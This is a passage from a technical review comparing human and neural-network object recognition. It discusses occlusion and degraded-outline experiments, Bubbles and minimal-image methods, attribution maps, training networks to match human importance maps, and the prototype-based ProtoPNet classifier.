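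Another experiment compared drawings that had lost whole parts with drawings that had lost the same amount of line in small gaps spread over every part. When people saw the drawings for 65 milliseconds, they did better with the ones that kept a few parts intact. At 200 milliseconds, they responded faster to the ones with gaps. Biederman's explanation is that people can match intact parts with memory immediately, whereas they need time to fill in gaps but then have every part to match. A system that only measured how much line was visible would show no difference at either duration.

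### Networks on broken outlines

Farid, Provan and Fontaine (1993), in *A Neural Net Investigation of Vertices as Image Primitives*, ran a version of the corner test on five small networks, each trained to recognise one object in images 30 pixels wide. All five matched the damaged object to the original less well when the corners were missing than when the middles of the lines were. For the chair with 65% of its lines erased, the mismatch score was 64.4 with the corners missing and 2.7 with the middles missing.

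However, the networks had learned to distinguish each object from random dots, not from other objects. Farid and colleagues also wanted a design that emphasised corners, and adopted this one after finding that simpler networks relied on vertical lines. The experiment shows that a network can depend on corners, but gives little reason to expect that most networks do.

In *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, Tang and Ley (2023) tested newer networks on regular polygons. After training on intact shapes, the networks classified more than 99.7% of new intact polygons correctly. Tang and Ley then erased 10% to 70% of the outline, either around the corners or in the middle of each side. Two ResNets and MLP-Mixer, a network that is neither convolutional nor a transformer, did worse when the middles were missing, the opposite of Biederman's result with people.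 A vision transformer did about equally badly in both conditions.

With 40% of the outline missing, ResNet-18 recognised none of the hexagons with broken sides but 66% of those without corners. For octagons, it recognised 95% of those with broken sides and 60% of those without corners. This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because Tang and Ley also found that networks tended to give the same answer to nearly everything as the damage increased. Some of these scores may therefore reflect that repeated answer more than the use of corners or sides.

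Polygons also can't test the central idea of the original experiment, because they have no concavities or separate parts. Tang and Ley call the versions without corners nonrecoverable, but a viewer can restore the corners by extending the sides. Neither they nor Farid and colleagues used drawings in which false joins hide the real parts.

### Vehicles behind other objects

In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) used photographs of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. They pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, over each vehicle. In 77% of the 500 test images, these objects hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle. All the models had learned from photographs of unobstructed vehicles.

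They also built a two-stage model that finds parts and then uses their positions to identify the vehicle. The first stage looks for small image features in suitable places around each point and combines them into scores for parts such as wheels and licence plates. The second stage divides the image into grids of different sizes and records the highest score for each part in each cell. It then learns how strongly a part in a given cell suggests each vehicle. For example, a licence plate low in the image is good evidence for a bus.

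| Observer | Nothing hidden | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| Two-stage model | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| Two-stage model, positions of parts ignored | 89.9% | 58.9% |
| People | – | 93.3% |

People scored far higher than the models, but the comparison isn't entirely even. People had unlimited time, and a red frame marked the vehicle for them. They could type any name, and Zhu and colleagues excluded 5,359 of the 25,000 answers because each fitted none of the five categories or more than one. If all of those counted as wrong, people would score about 73%, still higher than any model.

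The two-stage model beat VGG-16 by only 22 images out of 500, and its training included extra labels for 113 kinds of part. The most informative comparison is between two versions of the model, one of which ignores the positions of parts. That version scored 3 percentage points lower on unobstructed vehicles and 8 points lower on heavily hidden ones. This suggests that the positions of visible parts are more useful when fewer parts are visible. It doesn't show that ordinary networks use this information, since this model's designers built in the use of positions.

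Zhu and colleagues also tested AlexNet with a memory network added to restore incomplete patterns. This raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% for objects hidden by a uniform mask, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% for those hidden by other objects. A uniform mask mostly removes evidence of the hidden object, whereas an object in front of it, such as a cat in front of a car, also adds evidence for a different object.

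### A network that models what is in the way

*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CompositionalNet, which recognises partly hidden objects using an explicit model of occluders, the objects in front. A standard convolutional network first describes each position $i$ in the image with a feature vector $f_i$. CompositionalNet then compares this vector with a dictionary of typical vectors $\mu_k$, which act as part detectors. Each detector responds to patches that look alike, such as the tops of bicycle wheels or the sides of school buses.

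The spatial model stores how strongly each detector should respond at each position, for every category $y$ and for several typical views $m$. These expectations are the weights $\alpha$ in

$$E^m_{i,y} = \sum_k \alpha^m_{i,k,y}\; p(f_i \mid \mu_k)$$

$E$ is large when the features at a position are what one would expect there for, say, a car seen from the side. The occluder model produces a similar quantity, $O_i$, but its weights come from photographs without any of the target objects and don't depend on position or category. At each position, the network uses whichever model explains the features better, and then it picks the best view:

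$$s_y = \max_m \sum_i \max\big(\log E^m_{i,y},\ \log O_i\big)$$

Suppose a cat covers the place where a car's front wheel should be. The car model gives the features there a likelihood of 0.001, which would lower the car's score by 6.9. If the occluder model gives them a likelihood of 0.05, the score drops by only 3.0, because the higher likelihood is used. If the occluder model's likelihood is also higher than the bus model's there, the score for "bus" drops by 3.0 too, and the position doesn't affect the choice between car and bus.

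Kortylewski and colleagues report that the design recognised partly hidden objects much better than the standard networks it was built on. It also located the occluders accurately, although it was trained with only category labels.

CompositionalNet meets two of the conditions for part-based computation, since it represents parts separately and shares the detectors across categories. It uses relations in a more limited way, because each part has an expected place within a view but no term directly relates a wheel to a door. As long as the model selects the same view, the contributions of different positions add up. A model can therefore be additive without being a bag of local features, because the position of each feature may still matter.

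### From missing squares to real scenes

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, describe an earlier result that drew attention to vision transformers. In 2021, Naseer and colleagues found that transformers, which divide an image into squares, still performed well when uniform patches replaced some of the squares. They suggested that attention lets a transformer give more weight to the visible squares. But this kind of damage is easier for a transformer to handle because it leaves the remaining squares untouched.

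Kassaw and colleagues tested models on real scenes, using 88,000 images of objects from videos. The objects fell into 23 categories, and the images were grouped by whether the object was unobstructed, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. The researchers trained the models further on unobstructed objects only. Twenty people each labelled 200 images, and the researchers left the two who did worst out of the analysis. The table shows accuracy on the images these people labelled. Swin is a vision transformer, and Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images.

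| Observer | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

Each column uses only 184 images, so the human scores have a standard error of about 3 points and the differences between people and Swin could be due to chance. In the later published version, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2026) still place transformers modestly below people and above convolutional networks.

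CompositionalNet, the model designed for partly hidden objects, came last. It was already the weakest of these models when nothing was hidden, so occlusion wasn't its only problem. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that the new images are more varied than the vehicles in earlier tests. Many of them show animals, and a fixed set of expected positions may suit a rigid car better than a cat that can curl up. The result is evidence against this way of using parts, but not against part-based computation in general.

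Kassaw and colleagues also found that, as more of the object was hidden, all the models lost accuracy at about the same rate. A model's rank on unobstructed objects largely predicted its rank on hidden ones. Accuracy under occlusion may therefore reflect how good a model is in general more than how it recognises objects. The videos also include animals hidden behind others of the same kind, and Kassaw and colleagues couldn't separate these cases. If one zebra stands in front of another, a model that uses only a bag of local features can get the right answer from the zebra in front.

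Swin handled solid obstacles better than fences or leaves. When Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with artificial grids and lines, Swin fell much further behind people than it did with solid boxes hiding a similar share of the object. People might be better at joining the visible pieces, since a grid leaves no part intact. But Swin starts by dividing the image into squares about 4 pixels wide, and obstacles of that size or smaller hurt it most, so they may just spoil the contents of each square before the network can relate one square to another.

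A transformer design doesn't guarantee robustness, even to solid boxes. When black boxes covered up to half of the object, a standard vision transformer's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 36.7%. DeiT, which has a very similar design but different training, scored 86.2% both with and without the boxes.

### Which mistakes a model makes

Two observers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so experimenters also compare confusion matrices, which list how often an observer gives each answer for each category. Zhu and colleagues found that their two-stage model's matrix resembled the human one more closely than the other models' matrices did. However, they included correct answers in the comparison. People were mostly right, so a more accurate model would tend to resemble them more even if it made quite different errors.

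Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, analysed correct answers and errors separately. They covered photographs with randomly placed circles, leaving between 7% and 100% of the image visible, and showed them to 27 people for a fifth of a second each. They tested 24 models on the same images. What they call vision-language models learned from images paired with text, as CLIP does, and were then trained further on ImageNet. These models chose among fixed categories and didn't answer in sentences.

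Several of these models were more accurate than people on the covered images, while the accuracy of most models trained on images alone fell steeply. But no model matched people on which categories were hardest as closely as people matched one another. Two vision-language models made errors most like people's, but their agreement with people was only about half the agreement between people.

Many models trained on images alone often answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the image showed, and Tousi and colleagues point out that these objects resemble the circular covers. These models may be responding to the covers, which overall accuracy doesn't show. The vision-language models, like people, tended to confuse dogs with bears and trucks with cars.

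Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps these models infer the hidden parts. But one model trained only on images, more than 100 million of them, also outperformed people, so the amount of training data may explain much of the advantage. Sensible mistakes also don't show that a model uses parts. Dogs and bears have similar parts, but they also have similar fur and outlines, so a model using any of the three kinds of computation could confuse them. A more informative test would measure how the errors change when a particular part is hidden, for example whether hiding a truck's cargo bed makes "car" a more common answer.

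### Joining fragments into an outline

If a fence breaks up the outline of an object, the viewer has to work out which fragments belong together before finding any parts. Psychologists call this contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 50 people and 1,038 networks, using photographs of everyday objects in 12 categories. The researchers replaced the objects' outlines with short separate marks, at nine densities from 12% to 100% of the number that would fit. Half the participants saw line segments aligned with the outline, and the other half saw dots, which have no direction.

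People were right about half the time with only 35% of the marks, when guessing would succeed 8% of the time. The networks that could answer without further training mostly stayed close to chance. Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features, using 120 fragmented images for each condition. Their fitted curves imply the following average accuracies at the two extremes:

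| Observer | 12% of the marks | 100% of the marks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 83% |
| Networks with a trained classifier | 25% | 44% |
| Networks without further training | 7% | 15% |

Most networks recognised the same objects from complete outlines, so unfamiliarity with line drawings can't fully explain the failure. Networks trained on more images did better, with a correlation of 0.81 between performance and training set size. GPT-4o, a vision-language model tested separately, came close to human accuracy without further training.

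Both people and networks did better with segments than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference integration bias and take it as a sign that an observer joins fragments into contours. The bias was larger in networks trained on more images, and networks with a larger bias recognised more of the fragmented objects. Small networks that the researchers trained on fragmented images developed an integration bias and also had a higher shape bias than a network trained on stylised images. Their accuracy on full-colour photographs dropped slightly.

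But a single segment shows the direction of the outline at that point, which a dot doesn't. A bag of local features could use those directions without joining the segments into a contour, so it would also do better with segments than with dots. A stronger test would keep the segments in place but rotate each one away from the outline, which removes the alignment without changing the number of segments. If an observer did no better with the original segments than with the rotated ones, integration bias would have little to do with contours.

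In a later conference summary, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, the same team (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) are more cautious about how much contour integration matters. They emphasise that networks can recognise full-colour objects perfectly without it, and raise the possibility that recognising contours and recognising objects are separate processes in people too. They also report that every network did far worse than people on the fragmented images. They don't mention GPT-4o's result, perhaps because it wasn't among the 1,038 networks.

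### Completing a triangle

People sometimes see contours that aren't there. If three black discs each have a wedge cut out and the wedges face one another, most people see a white triangle on top of the discs. This is the Kanizsa triangle, an example of what Gestalt psychologists call closure, the tendency to see an incomplete outline as a complete figure.

Researchers disagree about whether networks do the same. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how Baker's group trained a network to distinguish wide rectangles from thin ones. The network also classified rectangles with illusory edges correctly, but the group found no evidence that it used the same information as people, and concluded that such networks don't perceive illusory contours. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) argues that this conclusion is too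 strong, citing a network's internal responses to three corners of a triangle without the sides between them. In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), most networks still classified incomplete polygons better than chance with almost 30% of the outline missing. But accuracy had already dropped sharply with 10% missing, and the study concludes that the networks don't show closure. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence, since a network's internal responses could show some closure while its answers remain poor.

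Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, looked for closure in vision transformers trained as masked autoencoders. These networks are trained to reconstruct hidden parts of each image from the rest, which directly favours learning how visible regions predict hidden ones. The researchers turned the activity of certain attention units into coloured maps. In these maps, the area of the illusory triangle stood out from its surroundings when the discs lined up, but not when they were misaligned.

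These maps come from selected units and a few hand-made figures, and Li and colleagues call the link between closure and sensitivity to overall arrangement correlational. The maps also do not show that the completed triangle affects how the network labels objects. In a separate test, further training on classification made such networks less sensitive to overall arrangement, so a network might lose some of this ability as it learns to name things.

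A triangle also has no parts to recover, so completing one shows at most that a network can carry out an early step in Biederman's account. His cup would be a better test. If a network finds parts as he proposes, its internal activity should separate the handle from the body in the recoverable drawing and merge them in the nonrecoverable one. The network should also name only the recoverable drawing correctly.

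## The image regions that decide recognition

Experimenters can measure an observer's average accuracy by hiding random areas of many photographs. If they also record which areas were visible each time, they can work out which ones the observer needed. This is a way to look for diagnostic features, meaning image information whose presence or absence changes whether an observer recognises the object. A model and a person may need the same regions without using the same parts, because an observer can take many kinds of information from one region.

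### Looking through random windows

In 2001 Gosselin and Schyns introduced a method called Bubbles. The experimenter covers a picture with a grey mask and opens soft-edged round windows at random places. The observer says what the picture shows, and a program stores the positions of the windows and whether the answer was right. After hundreds of trials, the program calculates for each place $x$

$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{correct}} W_t(x)}{\sum_{t} W_t(x)}$$

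where $W_t(x)$ is how far the mask was open at $x$ on trial $t$. If all places were equally useful, $D$ would be the same everywhere and equal the observer's overall accuracy. Places with a clearly higher value are diagnostic.

Suppose a picture of a dog is divided into head, trunk, legs and tail, and an observer sees each of the six possible pairs of parts once. If the observer recognises the dog in the three trials that include the head, and also when the trunk and legs appear together, accuracy is four out of six, or 67%.

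| Region | Trials showing it | Correct trials showing it | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Trunk | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Legs | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Tail | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The head stands out in the map, while the trunk and legs look neutral, even though the trunk and legs together are enough for the observer to answer "dog". The observer might be a bag of local features that gives 3 points for the head, 1 each for the trunk and legs and none for the tail, and answers "dog" at 2 points or more. It could equally be a part-based program that accepts either a head or a trunk properly joined to legs. Both give the same answers on all six trials, so we can't tell from the map which one the observer is.

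In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) applied the method to photographs of ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. Three groups of 15 students judged either the person's identity, their gender, or whether the face was expressive. The program split each photograph into layers of coarser and finer detail, opened windows in each layer separately, and adjusted the number of windows to keep accuracy at 75%. Students needed 33 windows on average for identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression. In the finest layer, the eyes, mouth and chin were diagnostic for identity, only one eye for gender, and only the mouth for expression. Because the faces were the same in all three tasks, these differences show that the diagnostic regions depend on the task as well as the object.

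Bonnar and colleagues also tested a program that matched the visible pixels to stored pictures and had no representation of eyes or mouths. Its diagnostic regions agreed only partly with the human ones, which suggests that people don't simply use the places where the pictures differ most.

### What the windows can miss

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, object that people may change their strategy when they see only fragments. They used figures like the Kanizsa triangle, but with four notched discs. Turning the discs slightly made the figure "fat" or "thin", and observers had to say which. The notches faced inwards in one condition, which produced an illusory square, and all faced the same way in the other, which did not.

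In an earlier experiment, people viewed the whole figure under faint random noise, and researchers calculated how the noise at each place affected their answers. Without the illusory square, people relied on a single disc. When Murray and Gold gave three new observers the same task with Bubbles, all three relied on two or three discs, presumably because they used whichever disc happened to be visible. A Bubbles map can therefore include features that people could use but normally don't.

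The noise experiment with the illusory square had shown that people also used the empty space between the discs, where the illusory edge runs. Bubbles can't detect this, because a window over empty space reveals nothing. This is a serious limitation for studying relations between parts, since the method breaks up the arrangement that people respond to.

Murray and Gold also worked out what the map measures for a very simple observer, who multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to choose between two pictures, $I_X$ and $I_Y$. On average,

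$$D = u + v\; b * b * \big[T \cdot (I_X - I_Y)\big]$$

Here $T$ contains the observer's weights, $u$ and $v$ are constants, and $b\,*$ means blurring by the shape of one window. Wherever the two pictures are identical, the bracket is zero, so the map omits that place however much weight the observer gives it. The noise method recovers $T$ itself, so Bubbles provides strictly less information for this kind of observer.

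### Crops that are only just recognisable

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) started from the whole picture and removed information. From each crop that people recognised, they made five reduced versions, four trimmed towards a corner and one with lower resolution. They continued until most people could not recognise any of the five. The last recognisable crop is a minimal image.

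Recognition often fell sharply at this point. Ullman's slides on the work, *Minimal Images Class*, show one pair of crops where the share of people who recognised the object fell from 93% to 3%. The slides report more than 15,000 participants and an average of 16.9 minimal images per category. A picture of an object is therefore highly redundant, because many small regions are each enough for recognition, but a minimal image has almost no redundancy.

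The recognition gap is the share of observers who recognise the minimal image minus the share who recognise its reduced version. It averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision models tested on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human recognition depends on features and processes that the models lacked.

However, each search stopped where human recognition fell sharply, which guaranteed a large drop for people but not for models. Suppose 95%, 90% and 20% of people recognise three successively smaller crops, while a model scores 90%, 20% and 10% on them. The search stops between the second and third crops, where human recognition drops by 70 percentage points and the model's score drops by only 10. The model's score also drops by 70 points between the first and second crops, but the test doesn't measure that drop.

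*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports a search that used the model's own answers to decide where to stop. The model, BagNet with 33-pixel squares, had a recognition gap of 0.99 on Ullman's original pictures. A bag of local features can thus show a very sharp drop in recognition, probably because the last cut removes a small region with decisive evidence. A sharp drop in human recognition therefore does not by itself show that people depend on the arrangement of features.

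The figures 0.99 and 0.71 aren't directly comparable, though. The first is a change in the probability that one network assigns to the right category, which can go from almost 1 to almost 0 after a modest change in evidence. The second is a difference between shares of people, and people vary. The new search still shows that the small gap in the original comparison came at least partly from the choice of crops. An exhaustive search by Srivastava and colleagues supports this, since it found crops on which a network had a fairly large gap and people a small one.

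Farahat and colleagues adapted the search to their two-stage networks, using four overlapping crops at each step, each 75% as wide and as high as the region it was cut from. In their earlier scrambling experiments, widening the first stage's receptive field beyond 47 pixels had helped little on sketches. They therefore estimate that the features needed for reliable recognition span at most 4% to 5% of the image, which is often less than an animal's head.

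### The components of a minimal image

A minimal image is a square crop, not a part, but it may contain several parts. In *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017) asked people to label what they saw inside such crops. People consistently identified about eight components per crop, such as a horse's eye or the knot of a tie.

Ben-Yosef and colleagues compared each minimal image with its unrecognisable version to find out which relations between components matter. The unrecognisable version was sometimes missing a piece of contour, and sometimes the point where two contours met. They added the relations they found to a program that learns to locate the components in new crops. The overlap between the program's answers and human labels averaged 0.48 when it used only positions and local appearance, and 0.62 when it used the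 longer list of relations, which included parallel contours, smooth continuation and a region containing a point. The overlap between two people's labels was 0.78.

They then removed single relations from minimal images and showed the results to new participants. In an image of a horse's head, they recoloured at most four pixels so that the eye was no longer the darkest point. They redrew a bicycle image as a sketch in which the contours of the frame were no longer straight. Many of these changes significantly lowered recognition.

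This is some of the most direct evidence that people use fine internal structure, but not all of it concerns relations between parts. Ben-Yosef and colleagues also count properties of a single element as relations, such as the darkness of an eye or the straightness of a tube. A bag-of-local-features model with a dark-eye detector would also do worse after the recolouring. Parallel tubes are better evidence of relations between parts, because being parallel involves more than one tube.

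It is also unclear whether people recognise the components or the object first. Once they see that a crop shows a horse, they may use their knowledge of horses to identify a dark spot as the eye. Object recognition and component labelling fail together when the crop shrinks, but this would happen whichever came first.

### Attribution maps and the randomisation check

Researchers can examine a network more directly than a person, because they can calculate how its output depends on every pixel. An attribution map is a heat map that assigns each image region a share of responsibility for the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

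$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial S_{\text{dog}}}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the rate at which the score for "dog" changes as pixel $x_i$ gets slightly brighter.

The effect of changing a region slightly may not predict the effect of removing it. Suppose a network's score is the larger of two values, the evidence from the head (0.9) and the evidence from the tail (0.8). The score responds to slight changes in the head's evidence but not the tail's, so the map highlights only the head. Yet covering the head lowers the score by just 0.1, because the score then equals the tail's evidence.

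Some maps have a more basic fault, which is that they can look much the same whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's connection strengths with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recalculated the maps. A randomised network can't recognise dogs, so a map that barely changes can't show how the trained network recognises them. Plain gradients passed this check. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives much crisper pictures, failed because its maps mostly trace edges in the image and look sensible for almost any network. Another version of the check retrains the network on shuffled labels.

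Passing the test shows only that a map depends on what the network has learned. The map could still assign too much importance to the wrong region, as in the example of the head and tail. Deleting whole parts from images for which the correct answer is known is a stricter test. Heat maps of matches to stored prototypes also need checking.

### Where people click and where networks respond

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient maps from 84 networks with maps of the regions that people consider important. The human maps came from two online games. In Clicktionary, one person uncovers regions of a photograph so that another can name the object as fast as possible. ClickMe replaces the second person with a VGG-16 network, which made it practical to collect maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. People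 mostly chose parts of animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

For each picture, Fel and colleagues ranked the pixels in both maps and correlated the ranks. They then divided the average correlation by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the human players, because people don't agree perfectly with one another. The best of the ordinarily trained networks, DenseNet121, scored 38% on this scale, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Half the networks scored no higher than a single map made by averaging all the human maps, which mainly highlights the middle of the picture.

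Networks' agreement with people rose with accuracy up to DenseNet121, then fell as accuracy rose further. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, had an agreement score of 22%, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. The decline also appeared with the Clicktionary maps, which people had made for other people, so it is unlikely to be only a result of ClickMe players learning to click on whatever helped VGG-16.

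Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016) found an earlier hint of this pattern within single networks. In *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, they trained classifiers on successive layers to distinguish animals from other things. Accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers, where the best network reached 97%, compared with 77.4% for people who saw each picture for a twentieth of a second. But agreement with people on which pictures were easy or hard peaked in intermediate layers and fell from about 70% of the way through the network.

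*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of newer networks and again found that agreement with people rose and then fell as networks became more accurate. The turning point was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half the variation in the human maps. Training data and methods helped explain differences in agreement among less accurate networks, but not among more accurate ones. Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks rely on backgrounds, overall image statistics and written labels that people ignore.

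The decline could also come partly from the maps, because gradients might be noisier in newer networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) addresses this by shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, which averages out fine noise, and the trade-off remains. But gradients may still describe some networks better than others. A gradient measures how a network responds to tiny changes in pixels, and adversarial training dampens those responses. The unusually clean maps of adversarially trained networks may therefore partly explain where the turning point falls.

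### Training networks on human maps

Fel and colleagues also tried to raise agreement directly, with a method they call the neural harmonizer. During training, the network receives a penalty for wrong labels, as usual, and another for gradient maps that differ from the ClickMe maps. Leaving out a standard penalty on large connection strengths, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i \Big\| z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(h)\big)^+ \Big\|$$

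where $g$ is the network's map and $h$ the human one. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, $z$ puts both maps on a common scale, and the plus sign keeps only values above the map's average. The network thus has to match the important regions at every size but not the absolute strength of the maps.

A harmonised vision transformer went from 28.7% agreement to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about 4 points. So the decline in agreement isn't an unavoidable result of higher accuracy. However, the increase in agreement is expected because the training rewarded it, and a network could in principle learn to produce human-looking gradients without changing much else.

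An experiment that the harmonised models hadn't been trained for provides better evidence. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs with only the most important pixels visible, from 1% to all of them, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. They measured how quickly accuracy rose as more of these pixels were shown. The harmonised transformer followed the human curve much more closely than the ordinary one, so the training had affected how the model used the important regions as well as their location. Linsley and colleagues add that harmonised networks better predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex.

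Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, changed the training goal without using any human maps. They combined two goals, assigning the right label to an image and learning which images are probable, and trained eleven versions of one architecture with mixtures ranging from only the first goal to only the second. Agreement with ClickMe peaked at an intermediate mixture, as did agreement with people on five other tests, including shape bias.

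Half of that result is unremarkable, because the second goal never uses labels and so training on it alone doesn't teach a network to connect its "dog" output with dogs. The informative finding is that adding some of the second goal to ordinary label training improved agreement while the architecture and data stayed the same. Learning what whole images look like may make a network less likely to rely on one convenient cue.

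### Cues that people fail to learn

All these maps concern features that people can use, but in *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) looked for features that people can't use. They built artificial figures from small coloured patches arranged in five straight bars. Each of five categories had its own arrangement of bars and a second cue. In one experiment, the second cue was a patch of a certain colour at a certain place in every figure in the category. In another, it was the colour of one bar. Either the arrangement or the second cue was enough to identify the category.

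People learned from 300 examples with feedback. When tested on figures with the second cue but no coherent arrangement, they scored between 20% and 24% in three of the four experiments (chance was 20%). They did no better when the arrangement was present in only 80% of the training figures and the second cue in all of them. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet favoured the second cue from the start of training, and relied on it almost exclusively when it was the better predictor. Pretraining on stylized images didn't prevent this, even when training changed only the network's last layer.

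People might have overlooked the cue because the arrangement was easier, so Malhotra and colleagues removed the arrangement altogether.

| Only cue available | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four. People still failed on the last two even when the experimenters told them what to look for, showed them examples and gave them three seconds per figure instead of one. People in a pilot study could point accurately to a single patch, so poor eyesight wasn't the reason. Malhotra and colleagues suspect limits on memory, because the learner has to compare several colours or places across many figures.

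People had less training than the network, which went through 2,000 images repeatedly until it stopped improving, and they might eventually have learned the cues with more practice. Still, a region can be perfectly diagnostic for a network without helping a person who looks straight at it.

To categorise the arrangements successfully, people must have used the layout, because every category used the same kinds of bars and the experimenters varied the bars' details to remove local clues. People could have represented each bar and its relations to the others, or matched the figure as a whole.

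### Same region, different evidence

A person and a network could both rely on a dog's head but use different information from it. The person might recognise a muzzle between two ears, while the network detects short brown fur that happens to be in sharp focus there. Maps of the regions they rely on could still be identical. Smoothing the fur inside the head would impair only the network's recognition, and rearranging the eyes and muzzle would mainly impair the person's. Neither change alters which region matters, so a map of regions can't replace tests that change the features within a region.

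Very different observers can also rely on similar regions. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) used Bubbles with pigeons that had learned to sort photographs of faces, and found that the birds used features that overlapped those people use. This overlap isn't enough to infer that pigeons represent a mouth as people do. BagNet gives an even clearer reason for caution, because it can't relate distant regions at all, yet of all the networks that Fel and colleagues hadn't harmonised, it came closest to people in how accuracy grew as more of the important pixels appeared.

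A region can also matter without the network representing it as a unit. Separate detectors for an eye, a nostril and a patch of mane would produce the same blob on a heat map as a single detector for a horse's head, especially after smoothing. One way to look for a unit is to compare a cover that fits the head exactly with one of the same size that hides half the head and half the neck. If the network only adds up local evidence, and the two covers hide equal amounts of it, they should lower the score equally. If it represents the head and neck as separate parts, the second cover damages both and should usually lower the score more.

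## Networks that explain their decisions by prototype parts

Researchers usually calculate an attribution map after training a network, and the map may describe the network inaccurately. Another approach is to build a network that explains its decisions with the same numbers it uses to make them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design of this kind, the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. When ProtoPNet labels a photograph "clay-coloured sparrow", it draws a box around the bird's head, shows a head from a training photograph beside it, and reports how similar the two are.

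Chen and colleagues justify the design by pointing to how people explain difficult identifications. An ornithologist might say that a bird's head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, but this explanation, given afterwards, may not describe how they recognised the bird. The idea resembles Biederman's recognition-by-components theory, although in that theory recognition also depends on the relations between parts.

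Chen and colleagues also stress that ProtoPNet uses its explanations to classify the image. This is true of the similarity scores, but less clear for the box and the picture, which the user looks at.

### One sparrow, step by step

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it to 224 × 224 pixels. A convolutional network turns each resized image into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, each containing 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each grid cell corresponds to a square of the image 32 pixels wide.

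ProtoPNet also stores 2,000 part prototypes, ten per species. A part prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. The network compares it with all 49 cells by adding up the squared differences between the numbers. If $d^2$ is this squared distance, the similarity is

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the vectors are identical. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001, identical vectors have a similarity of 9.2. A squared distance of 0.0195 gives 3.95, and a squared distance of 2 gives only 0.41.

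In Chen and colleagues' example, a prototype for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 with its best-matching cell. ProtoPNet keeps this maximum and ignores the other 48 values. A prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a different species, reaches only 1.447. The score for species $c$ is a weighted sum of these maxima over all the prototypes $j$:

$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,\max_x s_j(x)$$

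The weight $w_{cj}$ starts at 1 if the prototype belongs to species $c$ and at −0.5 if it belongs to another. With only these two prototypes, the scores would be

$$S_{\text{clay-coloured}} = 3.954 - 0.5 \times 1.447 = 3.23$$

$$S_{\text{Brewer's}} = 1.447 - 0.5 \times 3.954 = -0.53$$

so the network would answer "clay-coloured sparrow". The real sum has 2,000 terms, and the last stage of training adjusts the weights.

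To show where a prototype matched, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity grid to the size of the photograph and displays it as a heat map. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top tenth of the values.

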